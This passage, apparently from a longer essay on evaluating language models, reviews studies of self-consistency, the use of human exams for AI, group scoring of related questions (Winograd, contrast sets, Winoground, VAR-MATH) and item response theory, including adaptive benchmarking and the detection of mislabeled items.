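*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-consistency test to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On its scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 2025 average would be 0.78. Agreement averaged 0.89 when models judged valid examples they had produced, and 0.67 when they judged examples they had deliberately made invalid. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. These scores are not clearly better than the 2025 average, though the concepts were different.

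GPT-4o's result is more surprising. It would have scored only 0.36 on this scale in 2025, but in the new study it came close to perfect agreement on several tests involving examples and attributes. A model's self-consistency therefore seems to depend heavily on which concepts the researchers choose and how they ask about them, and the 2025 figures are not fixed properties of the models.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee understanding, because a model can be consistently wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes in a collection of physician-confirmed clinical errors, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical benchmark scores. However, they compared only ten models, and the pattern disappeared when they compared different concepts within one model. The pattern across models may arise because some models tend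 to approve whatever they see. Such a model would approve both its own good examples and its own incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) found that newer models had trouble with definitions when asked to judge them instead of writing them. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering and made a false version of each, usually by deleting a phrase or swapping a few words. They expected models to recognize the correct definitions and miss the subtle changes, but mostly found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 96.1% of the false definitions but accepted only 33.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 63.0% of the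 false ones and accepted 74.6% of the correct ones. The two rates average 65% for GPT-5.2 and 69% for Opus, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Much of this may be a disagreement about how exact a definition has to be, even though it looks like the reverse of a potemkin, with models failing on the definition itself. The prompt asked whether a "technical definition" was correct but didn't mention the standard. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of GPT-5.2's wrongful rejections and found that in 62% of them the criticism was accurate but went beyond what the standard requires.

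Errors in the other direction can even be a sign of knowledge. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare parts inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. GPT-5.2 accepted a false version that left out "in a primary element," but restored the phrase in its explanation. The explanation plainly reflects knowledge of standby redundancy and a charitable reading of the definition, which many engineers would share. Ejaz and colleagues didn't test any engineers, so this study also can't show whether the models' errors are unusual.

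### Should models sit human exams at all?

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI. They compare giving a model a human test to strapping a heart monitor to a robot's arm. The monitor will show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

They argue that makers of psychological and educational tests calibrate them on a particular group of people. The test makers try out questions on a sample, study how the answers relate to the trait being measured, and discard questions that don't work. The resulting test may be valid only for that group. Nobody would use the SAT, an exam for older teenagers applying to college, to assess young children. A language model differs from the original group much more than a child does, and the trait may not exist in models in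 the same form.

In a personality test, a model can seem to have a normal human personality just by giving the same answer to every statement. Agreeing with some statements raises the score and agreeing with others lowers it, so the model's score can end up near the middle of the scale. Human averages are also near the middle, at about 2.9 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Sühr and colleagues ask for evidence of *measurement invariance* before anyone compares people and models on a trait. If *X* is the pattern of answers, *ξ* the level of the trait and *g* the group, then

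$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, a person and a model with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give any particular pattern of answers. It is a statistical relative of Mancoridis and colleagues' condition, and it makes the problem with definitions easier to see. Suppose that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it, against 20% of those who don't. A correct definition is then good evidence, and would raise an even chance that someone understands to 83%. Now suppose that models which don't understand the concept can still define it 90% of the time, because their training data contain so many definitions. The same correct answer would raise an even chance to only 51%. The question is nearly worthless for models even though nothing is wrong with it.

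Invariance between people and models is hard to test because nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues add that invariance may fail even between two models if one has had extra training on, say, legal questions.

They also worry about the practical effects of impressive exam results. A model's success on the bar exam made headlines, and a federal judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. Nothing shows that the lawyers trusted the software because of its exam results, but the case does illustrate how AI's competence differs from a person's. Bar examiners have little need to check whether a candidate invents cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do.

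There are still good reasons to use human tests. Ernest Davis points out in a chapter for the OECD that educators and employers have already developed a huge number of them. He also urges caution, partly because computers have enormous, reliable memories but weak common sense. In another OECD chapter, José Hernández-Orallo reviews the difficulties of giving human tests to AI and looks for guidelines that would make comparisons reliable. He proposes 14 abilities that could be useful for describing both people and machines.

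Comparing models with people requires giving both the same test. An employer deciding whether software can take over part of a job, or a government trying to anticipate which skills will lose their value, needs to see how both do the same work. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at Cambridge, describes a recent article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human being. That is a fair objection to treating human ability as the goal of AI, but people who may be replaced still have reason to want to know how closely AI matches them.

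Sühr and colleagues are closer to the other side than their slogan implies. They accept that comparing people and models on human tests can offer valuable insights, and that benchmarks can rank models usefully. They object to reading the result as a measurement of a human trait such as intelligence. They also want AI tests to follow the methods of human testing, with defined traits and calibrated questions. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* has a title that seems to contradict theirs, but it also recommends borrowing the methods of psychological testing, not necessarily its questions.

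So we can reasonably say that a model answered more bar exam questions correctly than most candidates did, provided that the questions were new to it. But we shouldn't infer that it has the other abilities we expect of someone who passed, such as checking that a case exists, unless someone has tested those too. The best tests of those abilities would include people. If Mancoridis and colleagues had given their classifying and editing tasks to students who could define the concepts, we would know whether a 40% failure rate is peculiar to language models or common among undergraduates.

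## Should related questions be scored together?

Benchmark makers can write several versions of each question, much as a teacher might change the numbers in a problem to check whether a student has memorized the answer. A model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. The resulting *group score* partly addresses the problem with definitions, because a model that can only recite one memorized answer will probably fail another question in the group.

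Group scores are based on the idea that a competent model's answer should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and otherwise stay the same. Someone who can work out where two cyclists will meet can still do it if the cyclists have different names, and will give a different answer if one of them speeds up. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of test: the answer should stay the same after a paraphrase and change in a particular way after a change such as a negation. If the right answer is "yes", paraphrases alone would not expose a model that always says "yes".

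### Three models with the same accuracy

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed a general rule in which each group gets the score of its worst item:

$$\text{group score}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is item *j* in group *i*, and *f* is the mark it receives. If marks are 0 or 1, a group earns 1 only when the model gets every item right. The benchmark's group score is the average over all groups. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model that fails one item in a group probably didn't understand the others either, and that a model will seldom get every item in a group right by luck or a crude rule of thumb.

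Suppose a benchmark has five versions of every problem, and three models each get 80% of the items right:

| How the model succeeds | Item score | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| It has mastered 80% of the problems and gets every version of those right | 80% | 80% |
| It has an 80% chance on every item, independently | 80% | 33% |
| It misses exactly one version of every problem | 80% | 0% |

The 33% is 0.8⁵. The calculation is the same as for repeated tries at one item, but here the question changes between tries, so a model can't pass by repeating a memorized answer. The third model might, for example, always fail the version with the largest numbers. These models have the same per-item accuracy, although most people would say only the first has mastered any of the problems.

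In general, if a model has item score *p* on groups of *m* items, its group score can be anywhere from *p* down to 1 − *m*(1 − *p*), or down to zero if that is negative. For pairs there is an exact formula:

$$\text{group score} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here *ρ* is the same measure of similarity within groups used in the design effect. The group score is *p*² when *ρ* is 0 and *p* when *ρ* is 1. It is also common for *ρ* to be negative, which happens when success on one item tends to go with failure on the other.

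### Winograd pairs

The method grew out of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. Its questions come in nearly identical pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. A model that only associates trophies with largeness should fail one of the two. But the usual scoring counted each sentence separately, which lost much of the benefit of pairing them.

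Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, scored the pairs together and rewrote the 285 sentences in seven ways that left the answer unchanged. For example, they took "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" and changed the tense, made the people plural, or replaced the men with women. They then measured how often models, and people paid to answer the same questions online, kept their original answers. Models that had no extra training for the task switched answers much more often than people. Changes to names, gender and number affected the models most, while people had more trouble with passives and extra clauses.

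People's accuracy also fell, by about as much as the models' did on average, though from a much higher level. A group score of 100% is therefore too high a standard for understanding, even for people.

Elazar and colleagues applied their rule to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on Winogrande, a large crowdsourced collection of similar sentences. On the original challenge, it got 89.7% of sentences and 79.4% of pairs right. On held-out Winogrande sentences, it got 71.5% and 58.5%. They present the drops of 10 and 13 points from sentences to pairs as signs that the usual scores were inflated.

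If the errors were independent, the formula for pairs would give an expected score of 0.897², or 80.5%, on the original challenge. The actual 79.4% is therefore no evidence of inconsistency beyond the errors already visible in the item score. On Winogrande, the expected score would be 51.1%, and the model did better than that, with a *ρ* of about 0.36. The larger drop came from the benchmark on which the model's successes were more consistent within pairs, so the size of a drop means little until we compare it with what independent errors would produce.

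Group scoring was more revealing when Elazar and colleagues tested models without training them on the task. They replaced the pronoun with the object it stood for and blanked out the word that differs between the two sentences. In the trophy example, the model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "because the trophy is too," and then do the same for the suitcase. RoBERTa got 54.9% of the Winogrande items right, slightly better than chance, but only 12.5% of pairs, where guessing would get 25%. It must therefore have got exactly one item right in about 85% of pairs, which means it chose the same word both times and ignored the difference the pair was meant to test. Elazar and colleagues call this performance random, but a random guesser would choose the same word in only half the pairs.

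### Contrast sets

Winograd sentences came in pairs from the start. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) shows how to add groups of related questions to an existing benchmark. Experts take a test item and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. The original and its altered versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is *consistent* on the set if it answers every item correctly. The experts make the changes without looking at any model's answers, so that the set tests the task rather than one model's quirks. For most of the paper's ten benchmarks, each change took one to three minutes, and a thousand new items took about a person-week.

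The ten models were at or near the best of their time, and all did worse on the changed items. On IMDb, where a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was only 30.1%.

The changed items might simply have been harder. To check, team members who hadn't written the changes answered at least 100 original items and as many changed ones on each of four benchmarks.

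| Benchmark | People, original | People, changed | Model, original | Model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

People's scores fell less than the models' on every benchmark, but they still fell almost seven points on Quoref, so some of the model's decline there may come from harder questions. The human comparison is a good control that the study of definitions lacked. But Gardner and colleagues give only item scores for people, so we can't tell how often a person gets a whole contrast set right, which we would need to know to judge the models' consistency.

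Each IMDb set has two items, so if errors on the two were unrelated, consistency would be about 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is very close to what the model achieved. The lower accuracy on changed reviews is informative, but the consistency score adds little to it.

Scoring related questions together adds a lot of information in the case of grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders," the last four words describe the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency," the last three describe the demanding. A grammar-analyzing program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the changed ones right. It got both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs, compared with the about 30% expected if its errors were independent. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program had a fixed bias about which word "with" belongs to and almost never changed its analysis when the rest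 of the phrase changed. The same program scored 95.7% on the standard test of English grammar, which has few sentences that would reveal this bias.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" also warns that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power." A failure shows that the model's boundary between answers is wrong somewhere, but a pass doesn't show that it is right everywhere, because the experts who write the sets can't include every possible variation. Any finite test has this limit, so adding items to a group makes a pass stronger evidence of competence but never proof.

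### Winoground and the choice of rule

The most instructive dispute about group scores concerns images. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 groups, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants." A model scores how well each image matches each caption. To pass a group, it must score the right caption higher than the wrong one for each image, and the right image higher than the wrong one for each caption.

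A model therefore passes a group when it gives the two correct combinations the two highest numbers of the four. There are six ways to choose two out of four, so a model that assigned numbers at random would pass 1/6 of the groups, or 16.7%. The best model that Thrush and colleagues tested passed 14.5%, while crowdworkers passed 85.5%. The crowdworkers' group score was only a few points below their scores for captions alone (89.5%) and images alone (88.5%), so a strict rule doesn't always lower scores sharply.

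When both images came from the same photo series, most models passed no groups, because they picked the same image whatever the caption was. As with the Winograd pairs, a score below chance was a sign of a fixed preference.

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that only 171 of Winoground's 400 groups directly tested whether a model could combine words and images in the right way. Others depended on understanding idioms, knowing that lizards are cold-blooded, or seeing details too small or blurry for the models to detect. In some groups, a caption fits both images but fits one better, so even a perfect respondent could fail if it saw only one image and one caption at a time. Diwan and colleagues still thought the models' failures were real, because the models also struggled with the most straightforward groups.

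Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, went further and argued that the rule itself underestimates what models can do. Under their rule, a model passes if its scores for the two correct pairings add up to more than its scores for the two wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the first image 0.9 with its own caption and 0.7 with the other, and gives the second image 0.4 with its own caption and 0.5 with the other. It fails under the old rule because the second image scores higher with the wrong caption, but passes under the new one because 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 0.7 + 0.5.

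The new rule raised GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, from 69.75% to 91.38%. It raised SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model that matches images to text, from 10.25% to 67%. Part of each gain comes from a higher chance level. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, so blind guessing scores 50% under the new rule, compared with 16.7% under the old one. After the usual correction for chance, GPT-4.1 rises from 64% to 83%, and SigLIP from slightly below chance to 34%. The correction removes a much larger share of SigLIP's gain, but both models still improve substantially, so the old rule understated what both could do.

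Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 surpassed human performance, 91.38% to 85.5%, but the comparison is unfair because the human score was calculated under the old rule. The new rule could only raise that score, since any group that passes the old rule also passes the new one. The crowdworkers also saw only one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected them to do substantially better if they could see both images and both captions at once.

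Zhu and colleagues answer the objection that they merely relaxed the rule by pointing out that the model will also pass the old test after further training on the pairings it has chosen. But that score belongs to a retrained model, and the retraining relied on knowing that each image has exactly one caption in the group. Both rules are reasonable for different jobs. The new rule suits someone who needs to match a set of captions to a set of images. The old rule is closer to the job of checking whether a single caption fits a single photograph, though it is still more lenient than that job, which offers no other captions or photographs for comparison.

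### New numbers in old problems

Mathematics is well suited to group scoring because a program can produce new versions of a problem and calculate their answers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) does this with problems from AIME and the 2023 American Mathematics Competition (AMC). In one AMC problem, two cyclists set off toward each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the model must say how far from the first city they meet. *VAR-MATH* replaces the speeds with variables and the answer with a formula. The paper tests 13 models on up to five versions of each problem. Its *loose* score is the average over versions, and its *strict* score gives credit only if the model gets every version right.

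The table shows some of the results for AIME 2025, in percent. The expected scores are a rough calculation that assumes independent errors and the same chance of success on every problem. It also assumes that 25 problems have five versions each and the other five have one, which fits the reported total of 130 questions.

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Expected strict score | Actual strict score |
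|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 56 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 33 | 61.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 6 | 21.2 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 32.7 | 30.3 | 5 | 17.1 |

Yao and colleagues emphasize how far the scores fall, and attribute the declines mainly to contamination and to the fragility of tests that use one version of each problem. But most of the decline they report on AIME 2025 for the six models with 7 billion parameters comes from the change of scoring rule. The average decline was 72.9% of the original score when a strict score was compared with an ordinary one. It was about 14% on the loose score, which marks the new versions in the same way as the old problems. The strict rule would lower the score of any model that ever makes a mistake. For example, a model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all five right only 77%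 of the time.

The strict scores are also far higher than they would be if errors were independent. When these models can solve one version of a problem, they can usually solve the others. This is better than the falling scores suggest, but it isn't quite proof of mastery, because some problems are easier than others, which alone would make successes cluster.

Changing the numbers in the problems can still affect which model looks better. On the original AMC problems, SRPO-Qwen-32B led the smaller Skywork-OR1-Math-7B by 86.7% to 73.9%. On the new versions, SRPO scored 73.9% to Skywork's 72.0% under loose scoring, and 51.5% to Skywork's 57.0% under strict scoring. The strict scores are too uncertain to show that Skywork is better, but SRPO's 13-point lead is gone. Nearly all of it disappeared even under loose scoring, so group scoring added little to the new questions in this case.

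### Three paraphrases of each problem

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, used group scores to study what a model gains from the training that follows its initial training on text. They tested every model on three paraphrases of each of 100 AMC and AIME problems, with 16 attempts per paraphrase. A paraphrase counted as solved if at least one of the 16 answers was right. They call a problem *fragile* if the model solved at least one paraphrase but not all three.

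| Model | All three solved | At least one solved | Fragile share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before further training | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, before further training | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, as released | 20% | 45% | 56% |

Qwen3 learned to solve more problems and also became much less sensitive to wording. DeepSeekMath improved less, and more than half of the problems it could solve at all remained fragile. Li and colleagues also trained their own version of DeepSeekMath to imitate worked solutions. Its results were almost identical to those of the released version, which had gone through reinforcement learning. They infer that reinforcement learning hadn't made the model's solutions more robust, at least in this model.

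These group scores require a model to solve every paraphrase, but a paraphrase counts as solved if any of 16 tries is correct. A model with only a 10% chance of a correct answer on each try would solve a given paraphrase with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and all three about 54% of the time. So the 84% for Qwen3 doesn't mean that a user who rephrases a question can count on the right answer. On a single try, the same model was right about 68% of the time, averaged over the original problems, paraphrases, new numbers and translations. The fragile share also tends to fall as a model's chance of a correct answer on each try rises, so part of the difference between the two models may reflect their general strength instead of their sensitivity to wording.

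### Agreement without an answer key

Some evaluators check only whether a model agrees with itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The potemkin experiments included a test of this kind, and Mancoridis and Hitzig used 12. In one of the 12, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the rewritten question. On their chance-corrected scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

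Other evidence suggests this option is hard for models even when someone else writes the question. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested smaller open models, found that replacing the correct option with "None of these" hurt performance more than any other change, on every benchmark and for every model. Replacing a *wrong* option with the same words slightly helped most models on nearly all the benchmarks. The models may have learned that such options are rarely correct, a shortcut that ordinary scoring rewards.

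But a low score for self-agreement doesn't show which step went wrong. GPT-5.2 might have failed to choose "None of the above," or it might have left a correct option in the question and then rightly chosen it. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can be consistently wrong. The link between self-consistency and repeated medical mistakes became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their 12 tests. That test measures whether a model will write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. The drop suggests that the link has more to do with tolerating omissions than with consistency in general.

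Group scores that use an answer key avoid this problem, since a consistently wrong model gets nothing. They have other problems.

### Faulty versions and shared shortcuts

One item with a wrong answer key is enough to fail a whole group. If 6.5% of items have wrong keys, as a pessimistic reading of the MMLU audit would suggest, and the errors fall at random, then about 28% of five-item groups will contain at least one. A model that answered every question correctly would score around 72%. The effect is smaller if a program calculates the answers from a formula, because a mistake in the formula affects all five versions of one problem but no other groups.

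Rewriting can also change what a question means. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using grade-school word problems, each with a single numerical answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checks for changes in meaning by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash both the original problems and the paraphrases. In most settings, its answers to the two versions matched more than 95% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but if even 5% of paraphrases had altered the problem, about 14% of groups of three paraphrases would contain at least one that did.

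Group scoring also misses shortcuts that work on every item in the group. Elazar and colleagues tested for these by deleting the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large," and having the trained RoBERTa model choose between them. It got 40% of the original Winograd pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that may be legitimate, since anyone who knows that suitcases hold things could make a good guess about the trophy. But they also found signs that the model had memorized this famous example, and a model that has memorized both sentences will get the pair right.

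VAR-MATH has a similar weakness. Its templates allow problems whose answer stays the same when the numbers change, so a model that has memorized the original answer can pass all five versions of such a problem.

### What to report

An evaluator who uses groups should report the item score, the group score, the group score expected if errors were independent, and the score expected from blind guessing. The expected score from guessing is 1/2 on one two-option item, 1/4 on a pair and 1/32 on a group of five. A group score near the independent figure means that success on one version is a weak predictor of success on another. A group score well below it suggests that the model's answers don't depend on whatever changes between versions, as happened with RoBERTa.

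A group score well above the independent figure is harder to interpret. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the problems and has a 50% chance of solving each version of the rest. Its item score is 80% and its group score is 61%, compared with the 33% expected if its answers were independent. Neither score exactly matches the 60% it has mastered. The evaluator can show this split from the same results by reporting how many groups the model got entirely right, how many it got four-fifths right, and so on down to zero. The number of groups also matters, because a test with five versions of each of 30 problems still covers only 30 distinct problems.

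Which score deserves more weight depends on the claim. Someone who will ask a model each question once, in one form, can expect it to succeed about as often as the item score indicates, even if the group score is low. But a claim that the model has learned a method needs the group score, because a model that can find where the cyclists meet at 18 miles per hour but not at 16 hasn't learned how to solve the problem.

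## Should every question count the same?

Per-item accuracy gives hard and easy questions the same weight. This can seem unfair, because a model that solves ten olympiad problems has surely shown more than one that solves ten simple sums. *Item response theory*, which researchers developed in the mid-20th century for human examinations, estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. It supports giving some questions more weight than others, but not because they are harder.

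### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory treats each answer as partly a matter of chance. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes *b*.

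| Item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 (harder) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 (sharper) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 (blunter) | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |

An ability of 1 has meaning only relative to a scale that analysts fix by convention, because adding the same number to every *θ* and every *b* would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts often set the average ability of the models in the sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

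None of these values is known at the start, so the analyst collects the right and wrong answers of many models on the same items, and a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* applied this method to about 14 million results, from 1,000 models on MMLU's test items. It also split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the item difficulties separately for each group. The two sets correlated at 0.992.

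The program multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, which is valid only if, among models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on any other. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that paraphrases, shared passages and items that reward the same trick all break this assumption. They break it even if a language model retains nothing from one question to the next, because success on these items still depends on something they share besides general ability.

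### When the plain total is enough

If all items discriminate equally well and all models answer the same items, difficulty has no effect on the ranking. Suppose a test has an easy item (*b* = −1) and a hard one (*b* = 1), both with *a* = 1. One model gets only the easy item right and another gets only the hard one right. The ratio of the probabilities of these two results is

$$\frac{P(\text{only easy right})}{P(\text{only hard right})} = \frac{e^{\theta+1}}{e^{\theta-1}} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

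The ability *θ* has canceled out. Getting only the hard item right is less likely than getting only the easy item right, but the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for strong and weak models, so getting the hard item instead of the easy one is no evidence that the model is strong.

The same holds for tests of any length. With *x<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of a whole set of answers is

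$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{e^{\theta\sum x_i}\; e^{-\sum b_i x_i}}{\prod (1+e^{\theta-b_i})}$$

Only the first term contains both the ability and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through the number correct. Statisticians call this number *sufficient* because, once we know it, knowing which items a model got right adds no information about the model's ability. Ranking models by *θ* therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

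Under the formula used in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), two equally discriminating items on a shared test count equally toward a model's ability estimate, whatever their difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues write that a correct answer to an easy item affects the estimate differently from a correct answer to a difficult one, but under their formula this is true only when models answer different items.

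Difficulty does affect the distances between models. On a test where every item has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a score of 50% corresponds to an ability of 0, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore represents a slightly larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 90%.

If guessing gives a model at least a 25% chance on every item, the ratio in the example is no longer constant. It rises from nearly 1 for a very weak model, which guesses on both items, toward 7.4 for a very strong one. Getting only the easy item right is then slightly better evidence of ability than getting only the hard item right, because a lone success on the hard item looks like a lucky guess. Allowing for guesses therefore makes the olympiad intuition less plausible.

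Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, set out the converse, that if the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability, and answers are independent at each level of ability, then all items must discriminate equally. Anyone who treats accuracy as a complete summary of what a model's answers reveal about its ability assumes equal discrimination, usually without knowing it.

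### When some items count for more

If items differ in discrimination (*a*), the sufficient total is a weighted sum in which each correct answer adds that item's *a*. For example, if a test has two items with *a* = 2 and two with *a* = 0.5, all of the same difficulty (*b* = 0), a correct answer adds 2 on either of the first two items and 0.5 on either of the others.

| Model | Items answered correctly | Accuracy | Weighted total | Estimated ability |
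|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both sharp items | 50% | 4 | 0.86 |
| B | Both blunt items | 50% | 1 | −0.86 |
| C | One sharp item, both blunt items | 75% | 3 | 0.24 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but A's estimated ability is much higher. A even ranks above C, which answered more questions correctly. Weak models get the blunt items right nearly as often as strong models do, so getting them right is poor evidence of ability.

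Whether to weight questions by discrimination depends on what the score is for. If a hospital wants to know what share of its doctors' questions a model will answer correctly, each question should count in proportion to how often it comes up. A question that every model gets right should still count, because doctors will ask it even though it doesn't separate the models. Weighting by discrimination makes sense when the score is meant to measure an ability that all the questions share.

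### Choosing questions to suit the model

Difficulty matters most when an evaluator is deciding which questions to ask. The information that an item provides about ability is

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's chance of answering it correctly. Information is highest when that chance is 50%. A sharp item (*a* = 2) of exactly the right difficulty provides 1 unit. A blunt item (*a* = 0.5) provides only 0.06, and so does a sharp item that is two units too hard, give or take a hundredth. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Twenty-five well-matched sharp items would give a standard error of about 0.2, while an evaluator would need 400 blunt ones for the same precision.

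Researchers had already used this kind of analysis to shorten benchmarks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 carefully chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score on all of MMLU, but every model got the same 100. Hofmann and colleagues borrowed a method from computerized exams for people, in which the next question depends on the answers so far. Their system, Fluid Benchmarking, gives the model the item that is most informative for its current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

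They first estimated the properties of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, from the results of 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's initial training. They used two main measures:

- For *validity*, they predicted each model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that was meant to test the same ability, and counted how many places the prediction was off.
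- For *variance*, they added up all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and divided by the net change. A score that rose steadily would get about 1.

Lower is better on both. The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods that use random items.

| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | Estimated ability, random items | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
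| Validity | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, and most of the reduction in variance comes from choosing the items adaptively. The gain in validity is large for short tests but nearly disappears at 500 items, where the predictions improve by less than one place. An evaluator who can run a long test therefore gains much less from the method, unless small changes between stages of training matter.

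Adapting the items to each model seems important. With its fixed set of 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had a validity of 9.8, close to Fluid Benchmarking's 8.7, but its variance was 30.5, worse than that of accuracy on 100 random items. Other researchers had noticed this instability and written of a "false promise" of item response theory. Hofmann and colleagues reply that the instability came from giving every model the same items. However, Maia Polo and colleagues designed tinyBenchmarks to reproduce a full benchmark score from a small number of items, not to follow a model through training.

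Hofmann and colleagues also report that 50 adaptive items did better than accuracy on the complete benchmarks, with a validity of 8.8 against 9.1 and a variance of 6.5 against 23.8. The variance of 23.8 is puzzling, because accuracy on 500 random items had a variance of only 10.2, and using every item should reduce noise. The variance measure divides by the net change, so a few cases in which a model barely improved may have inflated the average. The validity results are easier to interpret, but they come from two pairs of multiple-choice benchmarks, so some of what carries over from one test to the other may be skill at multiple choice.

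### Finding bad items in the answers

Item response theory may be more useful for finding bad questions than for weighting good ones. Stronger models should succeed more often on a sound question. If the answer key is wrong, they will tend to lose credit for giving the right answer, so the success rate falls as ability rises. An auditor can look for this pattern without reading the questions.

Fluid Benchmarking avoids many mislabeled items because they are poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known labeling errors on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. But giving a mislabeled item a low weight doesn't correct its answer key, so it is better to find and fix the error.

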